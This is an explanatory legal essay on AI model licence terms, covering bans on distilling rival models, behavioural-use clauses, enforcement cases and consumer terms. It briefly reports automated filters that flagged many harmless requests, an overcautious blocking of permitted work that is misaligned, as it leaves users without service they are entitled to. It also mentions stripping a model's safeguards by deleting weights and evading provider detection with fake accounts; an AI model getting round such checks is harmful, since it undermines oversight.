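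Meta's Llama 2 licence forbade using outputs to improve other large language models. Meta dropped the ban in 2024 with Llama 3.1 and instead required developers to put "Llama" at the start of a derived model's name.

### Copyright and contract

Copyright would be the provider's strongest protection because it binds everyone. But US copyright probably doesn't cover outputs, and the provider has usually given away any rights it had in them. Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't cover model weights either, because an automated process sets them and they are functional. Courts protect compiled programs, which are also unreadable strings of numbers, but a compiler derives those from code that a person wrote.

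A distiller doesn't copy the weights, so, as Variant points out, the provider would have to argue that each answer is an adaptation of them, much as a film adapts a novel. It could also argue that each answer adapts its selection of training data, but taking almost everything on the internet involves little creativity. A provider could also claim that its model stores works the provider owns, but that would support the writers who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their books.

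Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, also argues that distillation copies a model's behaviour, which copyright doesn't protect. The law firm Fenwick, in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, expects copyright to offer little, if any, protection.

That leaves contract law as the way to enforce the ban. A customer who accepted the terms to open an account has probably made a contract. It is less clear whether someone has made one by using a service without logging in, as people could with ChatGPT in October 2024. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California held that Meta's terms did not bar a data company from collecting public posts while logged out. But a distiller who wants millions of answers will usually need accounts.

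### Whether copyright law overrides the ban

A claim for breach of a valid contract may still fail in the United States if federal copyright law preempts it. Most courts ask whether the claim requires proof of something extra that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Under *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 case about telephone listings, the agreement is the extra element, so contract claims almost always survive. The Second Circuit took the opposite view in a dispute over Genius's song lyrics, and Henderson and Lemley say the Sixth Circuit, and perhaps the Ninth, agrees with it.

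They consider the Genius case almost identical to distillation, since in both a company tries to stop a competitor from copying material that the company doesn't own. The comparison is imperfect because Google displayed the lyrics to the public, whereas a distiller uses the answers to train a model and need not publish them. A provider could argue that its ban concerns competition rather than copying, but that would invite a challenge under competition law.

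*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) opened a second way to challenge these bans. Bright Data collected and sold public posts from X, formerly Twitter, which X's terms forbade. Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, decided that enforcing the terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, which is the test for conflict preemption. X had only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts but wanted to exclude others from them as if it were the owner. Its terms would also have stopped people from relying on fair use and taken material such as user names out of the public domain.

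Henderson and Lemley think bans on training rivals fail for much the same reasons. The provider claims control over text it has told users they own, and it denies competitors the fair use argument it relies on when it trains on other people's work. *ProCD* wouldn't necessarily protect the ban from preemption, because the court never discussed conflict preemption.

But there is a good case that many courts would enforce these contracts. Alsup's decision doesn't bind other judges. In 2017 the legal scholar Guy Rub counted five federal appeals courts that seemed to follow *ProCD*, including the Ninth Circuit, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Rub wasn't defending every such contract, since he later welcomed Alsup's ruling. Henderson and Lemley concede that some terms may be enforceable against a user who really agreed to them, especially in the Seventh Circuit. Alsup also distinguished X's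 "massive regime of adhesive terms" from a contract that two sophisticated companies negotiate. A training ban in a large customer's own contract should therefore be easier to enforce than the same ban in ChatGPT's public terms.

Section 301, the preemption rule in the Copyright Act, may not apply to AI outputs. It covers only the kinds of works that copyright deals with, and when Henderson and Lemley wrote, no court had decided whether text without a human author qualifies. They expect such text to qualify, because Congress meant the rule to cover works too slight or unoriginal for protection. If a court disagreed, the provider would keep its contract claim because the output had no human author.

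Anthropic has argued both sides of this. When the discussion site Reddit sued it for scraping posts in breach of Reddit's terms, Anthropic told a federal court that the claims were really copyright claims. The court disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to a state court. It decided only which court should hear the case, but its reasoning helps anyone who wants to enforce website terms, including Anthropic. Variant thinks Anthropic would now struggle to defend its own ban against the argument it made against Reddit.

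The *Ryanair* ruling makes European law more favourable to providers.

### Competition law

A company may generally refuse to serve a rival, but selling to everyone on condition that no buyer competes is more suspect. Henderson and Lemley think American courts could void bans on training rival models for that reason. In 2024, for example, a court let customers pursue a claim that LinkedIn gave better access to its data to companies that had agreed not to compete. California voids non-compete clauses for employees, but its Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that restraints between businesses are void only if unreasonable.

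Variant is more cautious, because a distiller would have to show that the ban harms competition, which is hard when the provider is one of several. That seems right as long as the leading companies compete as closely as they do now. A court might worry more that they all impose the same ban, since a new company then can't buy its training data from another provider.

Variant also considers whether the right to reverse-engineer a product, which trade secret law protects, could defeat the ban. Most courts have not let that right override a contract.

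### Outputs that reach a stranger

The ban doesn't bind a company that trains only on outputs other people have published, such as the large collections that researchers share. Henderson and Lemley found that providers generally let users share outputs, so the person who published them may not have broken the terms either. Even if that person did, they may be a student with no money, and the provider can't enforce the ban against the company that built the rival model.

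Some businesses resell outputs, so distillers can also get around the contract by buying from them. The provider may have a claim against the reseller, but to succeed against the buyer it would have to show that the two acted together.

If a Chinese company distils Claude and releases the weights, an American company can train on the Chinese model without querying Claude. Variant gives Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, as an example of a model trained on open Chinese models. It expects the large American companies to ask Congress for help, because contract law won't cover such competitors.

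### False names and computer-access law

Henderson and Lemley conclude that two US statutes give providers little help in enforcing these bans. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids unauthorised access to computers. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren* (2021), holding that people who are allowed to use a system don't break this law just by using the system for a forbidden purpose. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, so it doesn't apply if the outputs have no copyright.

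That is right about customers with valid accounts, who are the article's main concern. Variant shows that the position changes once the provider has thrown someone out. In scraping cases, courts have accepted that a company may be breaking the hacking law if it loses its access and returns through fake accounts. The provider must also prove a loss of at least $5,000, and courts disagree about whether the cost of investigating the intrusion counts.

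Providers' terms also contain rules about accounts. Anthropic requires accurate account information and forbids customers to share credentials, resell access or bypass its protections. These rules govern access rather than copying, so copyright law is much less likely to override them, but damages are hard to prove. X's contract claim against Bright Data failed even though the court accepted that Bright Data was bound by the terms, because the only losses X claimed came from the copying and selling of posts. The loss is even less obvious when a customer pays for every answer it uses to train a rival model, and the provider would have to estimate the sales it later lost to that model.

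A provider's US claims therefore depend heavily on who the distiller is:

| Claim | Customer using its own name | Company that returns under false names after a ban | Stranger who finds outputs online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Very weak | Very weak | Very weak |
| Breach of the training ban | Uncertain | Uncertain | None |
| Breach of account rules | None | Good, if it can prove a loss | None |
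| Unauthorised access | None | Fairly good, if it can prove a loss | None |

In an interview published by Harvard Law School, the lawyer Louis Tompros made a similar distinction about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model OpenAI suspected in early 2025 of copying its own. He thought OpenAI's options depended on how DeepSeek had obtained the outputs, and that rapid automated questioning of ChatGPT could give OpenAI grounds for a claim.

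### The case for protecting the work

Providers argue that distillation lets competitors benefit from their expensive work. Anthropic has complained that rivals can acquire abilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them. Fenwick gives the example of a life sciences company that builds an excellent model of proteins, and a rival that then trains its own model on the structures the first one generates. If rivals can do this easily, companies have less reason to build the first model.

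This is a serious argument, and contract is a fairly modest way to act on it because it restricts only people who agreed. Henderson and Lemley would answer that terms that hundreds of millions of people must accept work much like a law, and that Congress decided that the cost of producing information is not enough reason to protect it. A ban on only large-scale automated collection would protect most of the investment and be easier to defend.

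The companies are also in an awkward position to defend a training ban. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's complaints alongside the lawsuit in which authors accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Anthropic settled that suit for $1.5 billion, though Alsup had already accepted that training on the books was fair use. None of this makes a training ban invalid, but if a provider persuades a court to enforce its terms, every website that forbids AI training can cite the decision. Henderson and Lemley suspect that this is one reason providers have not gone to court.

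### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' models, according to the technology site Gizmodo. On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It attributed 150,000 exchanges (prompts and their answers) to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said the three companies had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

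The accusations grew over the year. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told senators about nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026). It also alleged that stolen credit cards had been used and that users' transcripts had been bought from resellers. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

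These are the accusers' counts, and the later ones may overlap with the earlier ones. They also don't show how much the exchanges improved each model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are few enough that a company might make them just to test a competitor's product, although that wouldn't explain fake accounts. MiniMax's figure is much harder to explain innocently. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said that it caught that campaign while MiniMax was still training its model, and that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude when it came out.

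Alibaba had not responded when the state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which carried a reply from the Chinese expert Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and noted that distillation is common across the industry. A Fudan University commentary attributed the American campaign to unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. That may be partly right, since Anthropic itself linked the issue to export controls on China. Anthropic also agrees that distillation is a legitimate method. But neither reply addresses the charge that the companies lied to get their accounts.

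### Cutting off access

A provider that runs its own model can close an account without going to court. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was normal in the industry. Delangue (2026), who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, brought up the dispute the following April during an argument about Chinese distillation.

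The training ban is useful to a provider even if no court would award damages for breaking it. It gives the provider a stated reason to close a customer's account and makes it harder for the customer to claim unfair treatment. A provider can usually choose its customers without relying on the ban, but a large business customer may have a contract that the provider can end only for a breach.

Providers look for distillers by checking for unusual patterns of use and for signs that many accounts belong to one operation. Checking accounts one by one is much less effective. The 29 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba average about 1,160 per account, or perhaps 20 a day, which is no more than a busy programmer might make. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Anthropic,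 Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026). Some providers also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training, and OpenAI has threatened to ban users who try to extract it.

Stricter checks also affect honest customers. Variant notes that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, it set the automated filters so cautiously that, by its own account, they flagged many requests that were almost certainly harmless. Monitoring also means examining conversations that users may expect to be private.

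Closing accounts works well against a company that needs its account and uses its own name, but much less well against one that can open thousands more. If Anthropic's figures are even roughly right, exposing three companies in February did not stop the practice, although better detection may explain part of the later increase.

### Sanctions before lawsuits

No model maker had sued to enforce its terms when Henderson and Lemley wrote, and as of December 2026 apparently none has done so over distillation. Variant's analysis, written after the February accusations, discusses a suit by Anthropic only as a hypothetical. The closest case is one Microsoft filed in December 2024 against people who had used stolen credentials to access OpenAI models on its servers and make harmful images. That case did not concern training rival models, and Microsoft relied mainly on laws against unauthorised computer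 access and similar wrongs.

The defendants' location is probably the main reason. Anthropic's strongest claims are against companies that used false names, but those companies are in China, where it would struggle to enforce an American judgment. A competitor in California would be easier to sue, but the claim would be much weaker if the competitor had used its own account or had only trained on an open Chinese model. If Anthropic lost such a case, its customers would also learn that the ban is unenforceable.

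The companies have gone to the government instead. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April 2026. The bill would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and it would allow sanctions against them. In a memo the next day, the White House promised to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate their defences. Sanctions could hurt a Chinese company that has no reason to fear a contract claim, and they don't depend on who owns the outputs.

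The White House has not adopted the providers' ban as a general rule. In July it accused Moonshot of copying Fable, but Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation. He objected to distillation that was large-scale, covert and aimed at stealing American technology.

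### Whether developers accept the rule

Some developers have treated the ban as a rule of decent conduct. Henderson and Lemley mention researchers who called training on a competitor's outputs "stealing", and a report that a prominent researcher left Google because it had trained on outputs from GPT-4. The best example is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade its researchers to distil rival models and accepted that progress would be slower. As of August 2026, ByteDance was the only leading Chinese laboratory that Anthropic had not accused of distillation. Its reasons may have been commercial or political, so this doesn't prove that a rival's terms persuaded it.

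Many others openly ignored the ban. Developers published collections of ChatGPT's answers for training, and one group called its model GPT4All. Far more people agree that companies shouldn't use fake accounts or stolen cards, but they thought so before AI companies wrote it into their terms. The ban probably most affects established businesses and university researchers, who have lawyers to consult and accounts they can't risk losing. Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have threatened researchers over unwelcome results by accusing them of distillation.

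## Model licences that forbid harmful uses

A ban on training rival models protects the provider's business. Many AI companies and academic groups also include behavioural-use clauses in their licences, which forbid uses that would hurt other people, such as surveillance, harassment or disinformation. These clauses matter most for open-weight models, because a developer who has published the weights cannot stop misuse by closing the user's account.

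### The case for behavioural-use clauses

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) makes an early and detailed case for these clauses. It describes a developer who wants to publish a model so that others can check and build on it, but fears that someone will use it to fake videos or track people. OpenAI had faced this choice with its language model GPT-2 and at first released only a much smaller version. Ethical guidelines don't help much because nobody can enforce them, and legislation tends to arrive years after the technology. A licence is available immediately and gives the developer grounds to sue.

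A developer also knows the model's particular weaknesses. Contractor and colleagues drafted sample clauses from IBM's published descriptions of five models. One model predicted the weather from data on the north-eastern United States and did very badly elsewhere, so their clause forbade forecasts for any other region. Another captioned images and always produced a guess, even for objects absent from its training data, so that clause forbade using it to describe the surroundings to people with impaired vision. No legislature could write rules this specific for every model. Users also have reason to obey such clauses, since few people want an unreliable forecast.

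Clauses against deliberate misuse may be hard to enforce. Contractor and colleagues acknowledged that "licenses are only useful if they are enforced", and that a lone developer might be unable to take on a large corporation. If nobody enforced the clauses, they could become a way to look ethical without effort. The group hoped that corporate lawyers would keep their employers within the terms to avoid litigation, and suggested public lists of violations and help from volunteer lawyers. If a user broke the terms, their sample licence let the licensor disable the software remotely, demand its destruction and publicise the breach for a year.

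### How an OpenRAIL licence works

The best-known such licences are the OpenRAIL family, named after the Responsible AI Licenses initiative. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) explains that an OpenRAIL licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, including commercially, as long as certain uses stay forbidden. The version released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 is typical.

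The licence begins with a grant of copyright and patent rights much like the one in the Apache licence. An attachment lists the forbidden uses, which include harassing people, spreading verifiably false information to harm others, giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime.

The flow-down clause, which works in a similar way to copyleft, is meant to keep these restrictions attached to the model. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version, or lets others use it over the internet, must include the restrictions in their own agreement as an enforceable term, but may otherwise choose their own terms.

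The licensor "claims no rights in the Output You generate", but the user is accountable for the output and may not put it to any of the forbidden uses listed. The flow-down clause doesn't cover ordinary outputs, so a magazine that buys a generated picture receives no licence and makes no promise. But the licence treats a model as a derivative of the original if it was trained on the outputs to perform like the original. The restrictions therefore survive distillation on paper, though a licensor would have the same trouble enforcing them against people who never accepted the licence as a provider has with a training ban.

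Suppose the payroll company runs a language model under these terms. It can sell the time-zone function the model wrote. But the list also forbids fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, so the company would probably break the licence if it let the model dock workers' wages without human review. The licensor would be unlikely to find out. Even if copyright covers the weights, the ruling on World of Warcraft bots suggests the licensor might have only a contract claim, and docking wages would cost the licensor nothing. The workers would lose money but have no rights under the licence.

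### Meta's Llama licence

Meta's licences for its Llama models also allow most commercial use and forbid harmful uses, but they give Meta more control:

| | OpenRAIL licence for Stable Diffusion | Llama 2 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Where the forbidden uses appear | In an attachment to the licence | In a separate acceptable use policy, which the licence makes binding |
| Military use | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
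| Very large companies | Same terms as everyone else | Need Meta's permission above 700 million monthly users |
| Duty when passing the model on | Include the restrictions in one's own agreement | Supply a copy of Meta's licence |

McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses in seven licences and sorted them into 22 kinds of forbidden use. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some covered medical or military uses. A developer who combines two models may therefore have to obey two different lists of restrictions. The group recommended standard clauses with some room to adapt them to fields such as medicine.

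A use policy is much weaker if the licence doesn't mention it. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under the plain Apache licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Apache licence already grants broad rights and lists every condition on redistribution, which leaves no room for further limits. Qwen's model cards, the pages that describe each model, don't mention the policy either, so many users were never notified of it and Alibaba would struggle to show that they agreed to it.

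### How many models have such clauses

Behavioural-use licences spread quickly after Stable Diffusion was released. On Hugging Face, RAIL licences covered 1% of licensed models in September 2022 and 24% in January 2024, when McDuff and colleagues counted 41,700 of them. Text-to-image models were the most common type.

RAIL licences' share has since fallen. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, examined 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. RAIL licences covered 12.1% of these, or nearly 79,000 models, and conventional open-source licences covered 61.5%. The researchers describe this as growing adoption, which is true of the total number of models under RAIL licences, but the use of other licences grew faster. The two studies may have counted somewhat differently, though a fall by half is too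 large to dismiss.

The same study describes a website where developers can generate a custom licence, with ten compulsory restrictions and fifteen optional ones. Between March 2024 and May 2025, users created 308 licences with it, excluding obvious tests. About half added optional restrictions. Users most often licensed models, but nearly half of the licences covered source code. They rarely chose clauses about warfare or bodily harm, perhaps because they didn't see how a text generator could injure anyone.

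Some well-known developers have dropped use restrictions from their licences. DeepSeek attached them to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none. Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 106 (21.2%) referred to a use policy and 61.4% had permissive licences.

### What happens when others build on the model

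The flow-down clause works only if people copy it. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application on the code-hosting site GitHub. They grouped OpenRAIL, Llama and similar terms as machine-learning licences. Only 4.2% of the steps from a model with such a licence to an application kept that type of licence, and most of the rest switched to a permissive one. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has an OpenRAIL licence that applies to everything built on it. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 did not include its type of licence.

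*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, used a larger sample of applications and found that only 0.4% kept a machine-learning licence. By its count, 35.5% of all links between models and applications conflicted with the model's terms. Replacing a machine-learning licence with a permissive one caused 85% of these conflicts.

These figures probably overstate how many developers broke a licence. The researchers identified applications by searching for code that loads a model. Such code often downloads the weights from Hugging Face when it runs, so a programmer who puts the MIT licence on their own code has not necessarily relicensed the model. The researchers tracked licence labels and did not examine legal duties or conduct. But even if the programmer did nothing wrong, someone who sees only the application's MIT label has no reason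 to suspect that the model it uses comes with a list of forbidden uses.

The evidence on derived models is more telling, because a fine-tuned model contains an altered copy of the original weights. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) checked 908,449 models with automatic rules. In 8.05% of the links between a model and a fine-tuned version, the licence differed from the original terms. Among adapters, which are small files that modify an existing model, 56.67% had no licence at all. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) used software to guess missing licences and reconstruct chains of derived models. About 35% of the licence sequences already visible were incompatible, compared with 37% after the gaps were filled. The missing labels had therefore hidden many conflicts, but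 the visible cases were still representative.

Licences also tend to become more permissive as models are adapted. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) ranked licences by how early they usually appear in a family of models, and seven of the first eight were commercial or restrictive, mostly Gemma, Llama and OpenRAIL types. It attributes this to pressure to be open, which outweighs developers' fear of legal action. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) found specific cases of the same problem, such as models labelled Apache but built on Llama 2.

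Developers may give little attention to any licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 supply chains and audited those in which every part had an MIT, Apache or BSD label. These licences require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice, yet 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text. Among applications that used a model with both the text and a notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. Developers are unlikely to copy a page of forbidden uses when so few copy a short notice.

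In the same audit, 74.2% of applications on GitHub had both the licence text and a notice of their own. Projects there normally keep a licence file with the code, while developers on Hugging Face usually just enter a licence name in the model's description. If Hugging Face required the full text and copied it automatically into derived models, many more restrictions would probably reach the people they are meant for. A prototype from the 2025 study could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications.

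Copying the licence text would still not reveal how people use the model. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking compliance with these clauses "severely lacking". A scanner can detect that a program loads a restricted model, but not whether a police force uses the program to identify suspects.

### The Chinese military and Llama

In March 2024, a US government agency was collecting views on the risks of open-weight models. Henderson and Lemley recount that Meta cited the Llama 2 use policy as one of its safeguards. GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* reports that the policy prohibits "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and espionage.

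In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built on Llama 2 for military intelligence work. Two of their three institutions belonged to the People's Liberation Army. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report, made this public on 1 November. Reporters and outside analysts had found the evidence in academic papers, so Meta might never have heard of the work if the researchers had not published it.

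TechRadar's *Chinese researchers repurpose Meta's Llama model for military intelligence applications* reports that Meta responded with a statement, in which a company director called any use by the Chinese military "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The Llama licence let Meta terminate the researchers' rights and require them to delete the model, but Meta had no way to check whether they did. An American judgment would have been as hard to enforce in China as one over distillation. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, notes that anyone can modify models like Llama once they are released.

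Within days, Meta also made an exception to the ban for American defence agencies and their contractors. Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta’s AI Technology for Military Purposes* reports this change too. The exception suggests that the clause had mattered to American contractors, who risked a lawsuit and wanted permission, while the Chinese researchers had ignored it. In this case the ban mainly restrained people Meta was willing to let use the model.

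### Cursor and the name Kimi K2.5

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 is the MIT licence with one addition, which requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". The licence does not forbid harmful uses, but it tests whether a licensor can enforce even a simple, visible duty on an open-weight model.

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a popular coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. A user soon spotted the name in a web address that the tool used. Another user quoted the licence in a thread on Cursor's forum, *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, and asked why Cursor had not displayed the name. In November 2025 Cursor had announced annual revenue of over $1 billion, or more than $80 million a month, which was well above the threshold.

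According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, but added that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2. A Cursor co-founder said it was a mistake not to mention Kimi in the launch announcement. Moonshot employees' social media posts about the matter disappeared, according to the blogger deepakness's *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*. Moonshot's official account then described Cursor's use as part of "an authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models.

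Moonshot could have demanded the label or claimed that Cursor had lost its licence, but it had little basis for either once it had called the use authorised. Whether Cursor ever had to display the name depends on the terms of a private deal, which may have replaced the public licence. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that Cursor kept using the same base for Composer 2.5, released in May.

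The licence had some effect. Outsiders could quote a precise rule and compare its figures with Cursor's revenue, and Cursor publicly acknowledged the model's origin soon afterwards. But users would probably have objected to the silence about Kimi even without the clause. The clause's success also depended on someone noticing a stray name in a web address, which a more careful company would have removed.

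### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department is an example of a powerful customer rejecting a provider's limits. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to seek contract terms that allowed any lawful use of AI. Anthropic accepted most military work but would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

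The customer objected to the terms openly, so nobody had to detect a violation. The department argued that the law, not a supplier, should limit what the military does. Anthropic could only keep its terms or give them up, and it kept them. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose the military to sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day.

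Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and Hegseth's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend a separate designation under a procurement statute while it considered the case. The first order protected Anthropic's business with other agencies, but the Pentagon could keep excluding it from defence contracts.

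Both decisions were interim, and the courts were considering how far the government may punish a company for insisting on use restrictions, not whether Anthropic could enforce its own. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. The restrictions kept Claude out of uses Anthropic objected to, but they could not stop the Pentagon from turning to another supplier.

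### Terms that a statute requires

California has tried to give one type of licence term the force of law. Its AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden marker in the images, video and audio their systems create, so that others can identify the content as AI-generated.

If such a company licenses its system to someone else, the contract must require the licensee to keep the system able to add the marker. If the company learns that a licensee has disabled this feature, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. State and local government lawyers can seek penalties of $5,000 per violation from the company and an injunction against a licensee who continues to use the system. The governor signed the Act in 2024, and a 2025 amendment postponed its start from January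 to 2 August 2026. From January 2027, the amendment also bars websites that host models for download from knowingly offering systems without the marker.

This removes several weaknesses of an ordinary use restriction. The company can't ignore a breach to keep a good customer, as the licensor of an OpenRAIL model can. A public lawyer can act even if the breach cost the company nothing. The licensee's duty to stop comes from the Act, so it does not depend on whether copyright covers the weights. The rule for hosting sites may be the most useful part, because a few large sites distribute most open-weight models and are much easier to supervise than their users.

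But the company has to revoke a licence only if it knows about the change, so it has no reason to look for changes. Revocation doesn't delete weights from anyone's computer, and a person who downloaded them from an unofficial copy may not be a licensee. The Act also supports only the marker, not clauses against harassment, surveillance or weapons.

### Whether to rely on statutes instead

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. They are "of two minds" about harmful-use clauses. They dislike letting companies create legal duties by posting terms on a website, but also see that developers have few other ways to prevent misuse. Their best evidence against relying on the clauses is sexual imagery made without the subject's consent. Stable Diffusion's licences forbid using the model to harass others, and many people have used it to make such pictures,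 but Henderson and Lemley found no licensor that had sued them. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites that used altered open models for this purpose, in August 2024. The claim relied on California's law against unfair business practices, which long predates generative AI.

Supporters of the clauses reply that new statutes come too late. McDuff and colleagues accept that governments are better placed to manage a technology in the long run, but argue that licences can fill the gap until they do. The dates support this argument. In 2022, the licence for the language model BLOOM forbade using it to predict crimes. The European Union's ban on predicting crime purely from a person's profile took effect in February 2025, and it covers fewer cases. Congress did not make it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent until May 2025, almost three years after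 Stable Diffusion appeared.

A licence that nobody enforces fills the gap in the law only for people who want to obey it. That group includes most companies with a legal department and, it seems, Meta's defence customers, but it excludes most people who make sexual deepfakes of strangers. Henderson and Lemley are right that a statute is worth waiting for when harms are serious and deliberate, though the San Francisco case suggests that prosecutors can sometimes act under existing law.

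Henderson and Lemley's argument is weaker where the government is the user. The Pentagon also wanted the law alone to set the limits, but Congress had not banned the uses that Anthropic refused to support, so a supplier's terms may be the only specific restriction in such cases. Their main complaint, that companies impose terms on people who had no say in them, hardly applies to a defence ministry negotiating a contract.

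They also recommend that developers rely more on technical safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. But the evidence they cite shows that these safeguards currently achieve little for open-weight models. In one experiment, researchers removed a model's safeguards by deleting 3% of its weights.

Vague clauses can also deter legitimate work. Contractor and colleagues cited the JSON licence's ban on "evil" as a warning, but their own sample licence forbids spreading "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda", which is not much clearer. A researcher who studies whether a model can produce convincing disinformation has to generate some. If the licence bans that, a university lawyer may well tell the researcher to choose another model, whereas a professional propagandist won't ask a lawyer. Henderson and Lemley give this deterrent effect on good-faith research as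 one reason many such terms should not be enforceable.

Some terms also forbid things the products openly do. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered medical, legal and financial questions even though their providers' terms prohibited professional advice. Users who see this every day have little reason to take the other restrictions seriously.

Better drafting could remove much of this problem. The clauses collected by McDuff and colleagues show that some licences already allow medical uses in internal research with independent oversight. Adding a similar exception for safety testing to the clauses on disinformation and malware would make it clear that researchers may do this testing, though it would not make the clauses easier to enforce against people who intend harm.

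## Who bears the risk under the terms ordinary users accept

The terms that forbid harmful uses of an AI service also set out who pays when an output leads to a lawsuit. People who use a chatbot or image generator at home accept these terms as the provider wrote them. In *AI and the Fine Print Disruption of Copyright*, Kim predicted that AI companies would use such terms to settle open copyright questions in advance.

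*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) counts how often they do. In late 2024, Newman and Sawicki combined a venture capital firm's list of the 50 most-visited generative AI websites with a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to follow. That gave them 101 products, one of which soon shut down. Research assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025, including separate terms for free and paid plans. Newman and Sawicki then dropped eight products, mostly because public terms did not govern the relationship with customers, and another six because they raised different copyright questions. At least two assistants coded the terms of each of the remaining 86 products, and Newman and Sawicki resolved disagreements.

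| Term | Products (of 86) |
|---|---|
| Provider gets a licence over what users submit | 73 |
| User owns any copyright in outputs | 57 |
| Provider gets a licence over outputs | 54 |
| User promises that their use will not infringe anyone's rights | 36 |
| User must indemnify the provider | 75 |
| Provider indemnifies the user over infringing outputs | 2 |
| Disputes go to arbitration | 47 |
| User gives up class actions | 44 |
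| Damages are fixed or capped | 72 |
| Only the provider may change the terms | 76 |

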